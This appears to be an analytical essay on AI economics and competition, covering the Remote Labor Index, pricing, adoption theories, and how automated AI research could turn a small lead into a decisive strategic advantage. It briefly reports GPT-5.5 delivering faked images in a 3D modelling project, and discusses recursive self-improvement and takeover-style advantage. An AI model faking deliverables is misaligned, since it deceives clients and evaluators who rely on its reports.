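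The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built this test with the data company Scale AI from real freelance work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. They come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and the median project took a human professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The AI system gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare it with a paid professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, counting work that is nearly right as a failure.

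Out of 240 projects, 41.3% is 99 and 21% is about 50. Chance could move either percentage by five or six points, so it doesn't explain a gap of twenty. Differences in spending might explain some of it. In the July 2026 round, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 a project for Claude Fable 5, which cost more per word, and at $50 for the other models. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects in that round, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Early reports put Fable 5's rate at 16.1% because American export controls had interrupted its test after 218 projects; the 15.8% figure fits 38 successes out of all 240.

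The logit form, in which ability and difficulty together set the chance of success, helps explain how 5 points can double the number of finished projects. Fable 5.2 had 99 successes to 141 failures, and GPT-6 Astra about 50 to 190, so Fable's odds of success were about 2.7 times as high. Suppose that the same multiplier holds for tasks of every difficulty:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra's chance | Fable 5.2's chance |
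|---|---|---|
| Almost out of reach | 1% | 2.6% |
| Average Remote Labor Index project | 21% | 41% |
| Moderate | 50% | 73% |
| Easy | 90% | 96% |

The lead adds the most completed tasks in the middle of the table. On easy tasks, a casual user would hardly notice it, but someone for whom each failure is expensive might care a great deal that the failure rate falls from 10% to 4%.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view by using the models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he calls the gain on the Remote Labor Index "large and important" but finds the new model no better for most purposes than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model. Opus 5.5 also completed about 21% of the projects. Anthropic recommends Opus for most tasks and Fable for the hardest.

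### When a better model is worth buying

A customer who hands a $600 project to an AI system has to pay for the attempt and then for somebody to check the result. If the result is unusable, a freelancer still has to do the job. Suppose that an attempt costs $150, the cap for Fable 5 in July, and that checking takes $60 of somebody's time:

average saving = chance of success × $600 − $150 − $60

The customer breaks even when the AI has a 35% chance of success. At 41.3% the customer saves an average of $38 per project, and at 21% the customer loses an average of $84, so this customer would send every project to the stronger model and buy nothing from the weaker one. Cheaper attempts or quicker checking would lower the break-even point, and the result would be different if the AI succeeded mainly on the less valuable projects.

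Checking AI work takes time and effort. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 delivered faked images, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with AI ones. The AI evaluators ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, according to 新智元.

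Each buyer in this example buys only once a model reaches their break-even point, but these points differ, with some at 5% and some at 95%. As models improve, they reach the break-even points of a few more buyers each month, so total sales rise smoothly. Sales would jump only if many buyers had break-even points close together.

Models still don't meet some buyers' standards. Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its index, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none performed as well as Epoch would expect of an employee. Other buyers passed their break-even point long ago and have no use for a better model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks "already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Their benchmark covers only fields where they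 think the best models matter most, such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so the same company may not be the best choice for all demanding customers.

### Why the best model may not take the market

Developers can often switch AI suppliers by changing a few lines of code, because most programs send a model text and get text back. Routing services such as OpenRouter make switching even easier by offering many companies' models through a single connection. This ease of switching may be why the favourite model among Cursor's customers changed so often in 2025.

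Network effects are also weak. A product has a network effect when each user benefits from other people using it, as with telephones or social networks. One supplier often comes to dominate such a market, because a slightly larger network attracts the next customer, who makes it larger still. A person who asks a chatbot to check a contract gains nothing directly when the neighbours use the same one.

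The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. It fell about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

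The price falls fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology remove it. At the initial rate, the price of a given level of performance drops by almost 80% in 4.3 months, the size of Fable 5.2's lead. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, concludes that customers have little reason to be loyal to one vendor or to sign up for long subscriptions.

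These prices are for answering test questions, so they exclude the cost of the checking and repair that real projects need. Investors may also be subsidizing them. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss and that the curve might be flatter if it included those losses.

Open-weight models should increase competition further, since their users don't have to pay the developer. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor use Chinese open-weight models, according to a report by two Republican House committee chairmen that The Record described in November 2026. The chairmen also warned that removing the models would take years. If they are right, switching is harder than it looks once a company has customised a model and built products around it.

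Use of open models in the United States is still small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites March 2026 polling in which fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used open models. Data on business spending also give a figure below 6%. But open models have recently gained a lot of market share on OpenRouter and a similar service. The customers there tend to be sophisticated and to use AI heavily, and Carollo and colleagues think they may be an early sign of what others will do.

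The economist Alex Tabarrok sees less of a threat from open models. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that leading companies' new models are both better than the old ones and cheaper to run at the old level. A free model that matches last year's frontier therefore competes with a closed one that does the same work for a fraction of last year's price. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was such a closed model, and it undercut the company's own o3.

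### Why it might

A company pays to develop a model once, however many customers it serves. If development costs $10 billion, a company with ten million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, and a rival with five million has to recover $2,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on the next model. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that companies across the industry will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, power and chips between 2025 and 2032. That would be 3.63% of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railway boom took.

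High fixed costs keep small companies out, but they don't reduce the large ones to a single winner. Once several companies have built data centres, each would rather sell computing time cheaply than leave its machines idle. Airlines, which also have high fixed costs, are known more for price wars than for monopoly profits.

Companies also learn from their users. If programmers accept one suggestion and reject another, the company can train its next model on those choices. A company with a popular model therefore gathers more evidence about what customers want, which is a kind of indirect network effect. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong this effect is, because companies don't publish how much additional users improve their models.

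A small lead brings large gains most directly when customers insist on the best. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen gave two conditions under which small differences in talent can produce very large differences in income. The first is that hearing several mediocre singers doesn't add up to one outstanding performance. The second is that recordings let the best singer reach everybody at little extra cost.

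AI meets Rosen's first condition for some work. Ten failed attempts at a chip design are worth less than one that works, so some customers pay $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) for Fable 5.2 when much cheaper models exist. Anthropic also charges double for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. The second condition holds only in part. A recording costs almost nothing to copy, but every AI answer takes up time on a chip. No company has enough chips to serve the whole world, so customers the leader can't serve will go to the follower.

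Sales by company show a market with a few large winners and a changing order. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 how American businesses divided their spending on language models:

| Company | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

OpenAI lost almost half its share of the business market in two years, even though it led the Epoch index for nearly all of 2025. Businesses must therefore have been choosing models for reasons other than first place on a general index. Programming was their largest use, and Anthropic's models were popular with programmers. The consumer market was different. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Habit probably keeps many of them there, since people who use it for everyday tasks such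 as finding recipes have little reason to compare benchmark scores.

Investors expect a small group of companies to earn large rewards. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American listed companies since ChatGPT appeared, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). The seven have more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. But these companies are involved in building and supplying data centres, and some would profit whichever developer had the best model.

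### First movers in electricity, cars and computers

A company's profits are only a small part of what a technology is worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the total value of their innovations since the Second World War. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products. If AI is similar, the countries that gain most could be those with the most customers, wherever the developers are based.

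In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander uses history to argue against treating technologies as races. He says Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race and became rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford became rich from cars, and Mannheim and Detroit still make them, but Toyota and Tesla matter just as much today. The pioneers of computing were British and American, but the centre of chip manufacturing is now in Taiwan.

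Alexander allows two exceptions. The first is a technology like nuclear weapons, which a country either has or doesn't, with no slightly worse version in between. Stealth bombers are different, because rivals without them still had planes that were only slightly less stealthy. He thinks AI is more like the bomber, since a country two years behind would still have AI, though a worse version. The second exception is a hard takeoff, in which an AI system passes some threshold and then improves itself extremely fast. He doubts this will happen while computing power is the limiting resource.

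His standard for winning is very demanding. A technology can shift power between countries even if its inventor's descendants, like Edison's, don't end up ruling the world. Britain industrialised early, and in the 1840s its steam-powered warships helped it defeat China. We also learn little from the fact that every developed country has electricity, because using it is part of what makes a country developed. Some countries waited generations for it, and hundreds of millions of people still have none. So his examples are good evidence that inventing a technology first brings a country little lasting advantage, but not that adopting it late is harmless.

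### Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, explains the rise of some countries mainly by their adoption of new technologies. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarises his view that technological leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on spreading new technologies across an economy. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, which are useful in many industries, keep improving, and lead to further inventions.

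Ding contrasts this with the view that a country rises by dominating the new industries of its time. On that view, the gains come early, go to whoever monopolises the innovation, and are concentrated in a few sectors. If Ding is right, the gains come decades after the invention, go to the country that spreads it best, and appear across many sectors. He can check these differences against the historical record.

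In explaining the first industrial revolution, Ding gives more weight to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many trades than to Britain's cotton mills and steam engines, which usually get the credit. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machines.

Around 1900, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and was strong in electrical equipment, so a theory based on leading industries would have predicted that it would become the leading economy. The United States pulled ahead in productivity instead. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and American colleges were training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers.

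Ding's third case is Japan's failure to overtake the United States. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans feared that it would become the leading economy. But computers spread more widely through American industry, helped by universities that had built up computer science as a subject, and Japan never caught up with American productivity.

According to Ding, the successful countries share a broad supply of people with middling technical skills. This implies a policy of training many competent users as well as a few brilliant researchers. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) develops this into a proposal for the US government, arguing that national security officials are preparing for a sprint when they are in a "diffusion marathon".

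Three cases can't establish a general law, especially when the theory came after the outcomes were known. Japan's stagnation also had other causes, including the collapse of its property and share prices after 1990. In all three cases, followers could eventually buy or copy the important machines. An AI company, by contrast, can withdraw a model from foreign users in an afternoon, as the interrupted test of Fable 5 suggests, so access could depend on politics in a way that access to lathes did not. That matters less if a follower has its own model a few months behind.

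### Quality multiplied by adoption

A simple formula shows when adoption outweighs a technical lead:

useful work = quality of the AI × share of work that uses it

Country A has the better AI, with a quality of 1.10, and uses it in 30% of its work. Country B's AI has a quality of 1.00, and Country B uses it in 40% of its work.

A: 1.10 × 0.30 = 0.33

B: 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40

B gets 21% more useful work from AI although its models are worse. A could match B by raising its share of work to 36.4% or its models' quality to 1.33.

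The example's result depends on the assumed quality gap of 10%, and the real gap varies with the kind of work. On work like the projects in the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 finished about twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra, which is a quality ratio of about 2. With a quality of 2.00, A would get 0.60 and be well ahead of B. For simple correspondence, the ratio might be 1.01. An economy contains both kinds of work, but people currently use AI far more for the second kind.

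The two factors aren't independent either. When a model improves enough to cross a buyer's break-even point, as in the example of the $600 project, adoption rises too. If A's better AI raised its share of work from 30% to 40%, A would get 0.44 and overtake B. But better quality doesn't necessarily lead to more adoption. In Ding's historical cases, the best technology often sat unused because too few people knew what to do with it.

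We can also express the lead in time. Suppose AI adds a constant amount to growth each year, two countries adopt it equally fast, and one is seven months behind in quality, which was China's average lag from 2023 to 2025. The leader's extra output is then the yearly addition multiplied by seven twelfths. *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two very different estimates of the yearly addition. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over a decade. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add no more than 0.66% in total over ten years.

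A seven-month lead is worth about 1% of national output by Anthropic's estimate and about 0.04% by Acemoglu's, though the comparison is rough because the two measure productivity differently. A country with equally good models that took five years longer to adopt them would lose 9% by Anthropic's estimate and 0.3% by Acemoglu's. If AI's contribution to growth stays constant, a lead of several months brings a modest, proportionate gain, and slow adoption is the greater danger. Both estimates predate most of the progress on the Remote Labor Index, where the best result was 2.5% in October 2025.

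### Who uses AI

Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, CFR reports. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest rates of use, while the United States, which has most of the best models, ranked 24th. CFR attributes the two small countries' high adoption to investment in fast internet and digital training.

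It is harder to say whether Americans or Chinese use AI more, because estimates of American use differ widely. Microsoft's figure for the United States was 28.3% of working-age people, while a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in August 2025. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 602 million users in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. That share falls between the two American figures, but it is measured against a population that includes children and pensioners.

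User counts also give equal weight to someone who asks one question a month and someone who works with AI all day. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. Among firms, however, heavy use was still rare in late 2025. In a European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand European companies, 27% did not use AI, 33% used it infrequently, 31% moderately and 7% significantly. The obstacle they named most often was a lack of AI skills, which fits Ding's emphasis on training. Carollo and colleagues likewise find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

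### What AI has added to output so far

So far, AI's clearest effects on the American economy have come from the building of data centres and the stock market boom that accompanied it. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated both effects with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. He compared the actual economy with a simulated one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above the trend, but it had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the equipment came from abroad, so much of the money added to other countries' output. The stock market boom made shareholders richer and readier to spend, which brought the total effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

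These effects come from demand and are weak evidence of what AI does for the people who use it. They would also shrink if the boom ended. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimate.

The productivity statistics are compatible with AI having a small effect or none. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, gives average growth of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since, so the latest figure is above the recent average but below the earlier one. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Jerome Powell, then chairman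 of the Federal Reserve, said much the same in March 2026 and suggested that firms had learned to economise during the pandemic's labour shortage.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his view that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend time and money on training and new procedures. Official statistics count this spending as a cost, so measured productivity stagnates or dips before it rises. Productivity growth had doubled in 2025, which fitted his account, but the later figure of 2.1% is at the low end of the past two years' range, so the acceleration has not continued. The J-curve is also difficult to refute in its early years, because weak statistics in that period fit it whether or not productivity later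 rises.

### AI that can do whole jobs

Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose economic benefits came slowly. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) notes that factories were laid out around one large central engine, which drove every machine through belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor changed little. The real gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work. Rinehart cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations opened, and that it took about two more decades to reach half.

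AI may not need to wait for new buildings, because it reaches customers over the internet, on computers they already own. More importantly, a system that could do an entire job would fit into a firm as a new employee does, with a login and instructions from a manager, so the firm would not have to break its work into pieces that suit a machine. The system could also do much of the reorganising itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such a system a "drop-in remote worker" in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it might arrive before firms had finished integrating earlier, weaker models, and that AI's economic value could then jump. In terms of the $600 project, many buyers would cross their break-even points at about the same time.

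The Remote Labor Index is the nearest existing test of this idea, because it uses complete projects. The best result rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. 新智元 adds that project length predicts failure in programming but not on this test, so length alone may not put a job out of reach. But a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends on delivery, while an employee has to work out what needs doing, remember last month's decisions and notice when a customer is unhappy. None of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for employees. Other delays have little to do with the models' ability. A hospital must know who is liable for an error, and a building firm still needs people on site.

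If AI that can do whole jobs spreads quickly, Ding's bottleneck of skilled people will matter less and chips will matter more, because the number of AI workers a country can run depends on its computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With equally good and efficient models, American data centres could run about seven times as many AI workers as China's could. Firms in other countries could rent many of these workers, though, so some of the gain would go to those countries.

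## When AI speeds up AI research

A company or country could use some of its AI workers to do AI research. If they help build a better model, that model does better research, and progress speeds up. This is the main reason to think that a lead of a few months, which brings modest gains today, could one day decide the outcome. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but sets out its supporters' argument that once AI can greatly accelerate AI research, both AGI and a decisive strategic advantage are close.

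According to this argument, the follower can do everything the leader did, equally well, six months later, and still fall much further behind in capability.

### The same lag at different speeds

Let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t, measured in a unit such as useful research done per month, so that "twice as capable" has a clear meaning. The follower takes the same path with a fixed lag, L, so its capability is C(t − L).

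ratio = C(t) / C(t − L)

If capability doubles every D months and the follower lags by L months, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of six months, the leader is always twice as capable. The absolute difference keeps growing, which matters under the logit form of a contest but not under the ratio form.

If automated AI research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lag eventually produces a ratio of 2^6, or 64. The ratio is about 3.6 one month after the leader speeds up, and it reaches 64 after six months, when the follower reaches the same point and speeds up too. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in three years at its earlier pace.

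Progress could also accelerate continuously. The usual formula for this is a hyperbola:

C = k / (T − t)

Here k is a constant and T is a date, the one on which the formula gives infinity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the curve has to fail some time before T. Until it does, each doubling takes half of the time remaining. Putting the follower's lag into the formula gives:

ratio = 1 + L / (T − t)

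| Pace of progress | Leader's capability ÷ follower's, six-month lag | Leader's share of a proportionate prize |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, doubling every six months | 2 | 67 of 100 |
| Steady, doubling every month | 64 | 98.5 of 100 |
| Hyperbolic, two years before T | 1.25 | 56 of 100 |
| Hyperbolic, six months before T | 2 | 67 of 100 |
| Hyperbolic, one month before T | 7 | 87.5 of 100 |

Under the proportionate rule in the last column, a leader with a ratio of 64 gets nearly all of the gains. So even if Ng is right that AI rewards capability in proportion, the reward for a six-month lead could still look like winner-take-all.

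These ratios don't last if progress levels off. The follower reaches the same ceiling six months after the leader, and the ratio returns to 1. The leader then keeps an advantage only if it used those six months to do something the follower can't undo by catching up.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his own objection to it

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improves gradually. Many people who expect gradual improvement also expect power to remain spread among several projects, because they think someone will always be close behind the leader. Kokotajlo took his picture of gradual progress from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

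Kokotajlo noted that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships had appeared. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. No country had the chance, because its rivals were never 30 years behind. But if everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to 30 years, and technology projects sometimes have leads of that size. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if progress is gradual.

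Kokotajlo also offered a simple model of how the lead would grow, in which each project can build on all public discoveries and its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries therefore makes new ones fastest, even though the rest of the world together makes more. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because the same people and institutions would be involved. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project.

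He equated a six-month lead in the middle of the transition with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which is too generous. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. By his own standard of 30 years, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo identified a more serious mistake of his own. He had confused a lead in private ideas with a lead in time. He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is the fixed-lag case, and it assumes that each car relies on its own engine. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing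 both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks a lot.

Whether acceleration turns a small lead into a decisive one depends largely on how much of the acceleration the follower shares. Suppose that the follower is six months behind, that capability doubles every six months, and that each doubling takes the same number of ideas. Progress then becomes ten times as fast, so capability doubles about every 18 days. If the lag stays at six months, it now covers ten doublings, and the leader is about 1,000 times as capable as the follower. If the leader's stock of private ideas stays the same instead, the lag falls to about 18 days and the leader is still only twice as capable.

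Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, although he still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. Today, AI companies share some of the research speedup from their models and keep some for themselves. When Anthropic or OpenAI sells a model that is good at programming, researchers at rival companies can use it too. But the companies use stronger models internally before releasing them, and a company that kept its best automated researcher to itself for six months would have a speedup that its rivals lacked.

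### Whether the loop sustains itself

People call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use the term for any help AI gives to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the last sense, defining it as a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet".

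The strength of the feedback matters more for the gap between rivals than whether people are still involved. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate that strength in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered a world in which AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays the same. Better software lets those chips run more and better AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. To see which effect is stronger, they used q, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

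If q is exactly 1, the effects balance and progress is exponential. If q is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^((1 − q) / q)

The best data Eth and Davidson had came from computer vision, where q was about 1.4. At that value, each doubling would take 18% less time than the previous one. If the first took six months, an infinite series of doublings would fit into 33 months, so real progress would have to run into some limit before then. At a q of 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and progress would slow down. Eth and Davidson considered an explosion a serious possibility, but a modest error in q would change whether progress speeds up or slows down.

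A fixed lag also puts a follower further behind in software efficiency when q is 1.4 than on the simple hyperbola. A year before T, a follower six months behind would have about a quarter of the leader's efficiency, compared with two thirds on the simple hyperbola.

Estimates of q come from years in which researchers and computing power grew together. Researchers need chips to try out their ideas, and if the supply of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Here is a strict version of that objection, with today's amounts of research labour and computing power both set to 1:

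research effort = 2 / (1 / labour + 1 / computing power)

Multiplying labour by 100 raises research effort from 1 to 1.98, and multiplying it by a million still leaves effort below 2. Economists call two inputs complements when more of one is of little use without the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI research. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power were substitutes in the basic model, but complements in the model that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Ten years of data from four companies aren't enough to settle the question.

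Some ideas may also pay off only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, saves 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would never reach the scale at which such ideas become valuable. Davidson agrees that this weakens the loop, but probably only slightly. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and scale doesn't change much in that time.

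Limited computing power caps the leader's speed and therefore the ratio between leader and follower. If chips prevent research from going more than four times as fast as now, a six-month doubling time can't fall below six weeks, and a six-month lag produces a ratio of at most 16. But if chips are the bottleneck, a follower with fewer of them would also accelerate less, so the lag would grow. China could fall further behind this way, because the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power since 2022. The lag between two American companies with similar numbers of chips would be less likely to grow.

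### Leaks and time spent on safety

Leaks limit how far behind a follower can fall, but they have to be fast to keep the gap in capability small. If every discovery reaches the follower within six months, the follower is never more than six months behind. If capability doubles every month, though, the leader could still be 64 times as capable as the follower. To keep that ratio at 2, discoveries would have to leak within a month. A thief who copied the leader's model would catch up at once, but after a single theft, it would have to keep up using its own chips and staff.

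The leader might also choose to slow down. A company that is unsure whether its new model is safe could stop for three months to test it, which would shrink its six-month lead to three months. When capability doubles every six months, that pause reduces the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's from 2 to 1.4. When it doubles every month, the same pause reduces the ratio from 64 to 8. With faster progress, the leader loses more of its advantage by pausing but is still further ahead afterward. Starting from 64, it could stop for five months and still be twice as capable as the follower, provided it knew that the lag was six months.

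In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits, each promising not to train models beyond a certain level until it could understand and monitor its AI's behavior well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that he was eager to work on shared measures, because companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

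A shared limit works like a plateau in the fixed-lag formula. The leader reaches it and waits, the follower reaches it six months later, and the ratio falls to 1 unless the leader has already met the condition for moving on. A leader that agrees to such a limit therefore gives up a large part of its lead and will want to know that the follower would stop there too.

### Evidence from inside the companies

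Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of the year.

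The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures the share of work Claude leads rather than the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A tenfold increase would require Claude to do 90% instantly. The real speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude leads the easy parts and people spend extra time checking the results.

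The hardest part of research to automate may be deciding what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that had Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The amount of code written is a less informative measure. Anthropic has reported that one of its models led to an eightfold increase in the lines of code that engineers added to its software, but METR warned in July that such numbers are hard to translate into research productivity.

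For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

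The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removal makes METR's conclusions harder to check and shows Anthropic hoarding discoveries, as Kokotajlo had expected leading companies to do.

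In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson considers what METR's finding implies for the feedback loop. He divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He has become much more confident in the first step but has changed his mind only slightly about the second. A doubling of speed without faster growth in computing power counts against the strictest kind of bottleneck, but is compatible with a ceiling at several times today's pace. He thinks the evidence makes an intelligence explosion more likely, but that "it could still go either way".

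Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling of its fastest earlier pace as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the compounding. A single permanent doubling of speed would shorten a six-month doubling time to three months and raise the ratio for a six-month lag from 2 to 4, where it would stay.

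### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before the company trains it on particular skills. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text, measured by log-perplexity, also known as loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

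Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

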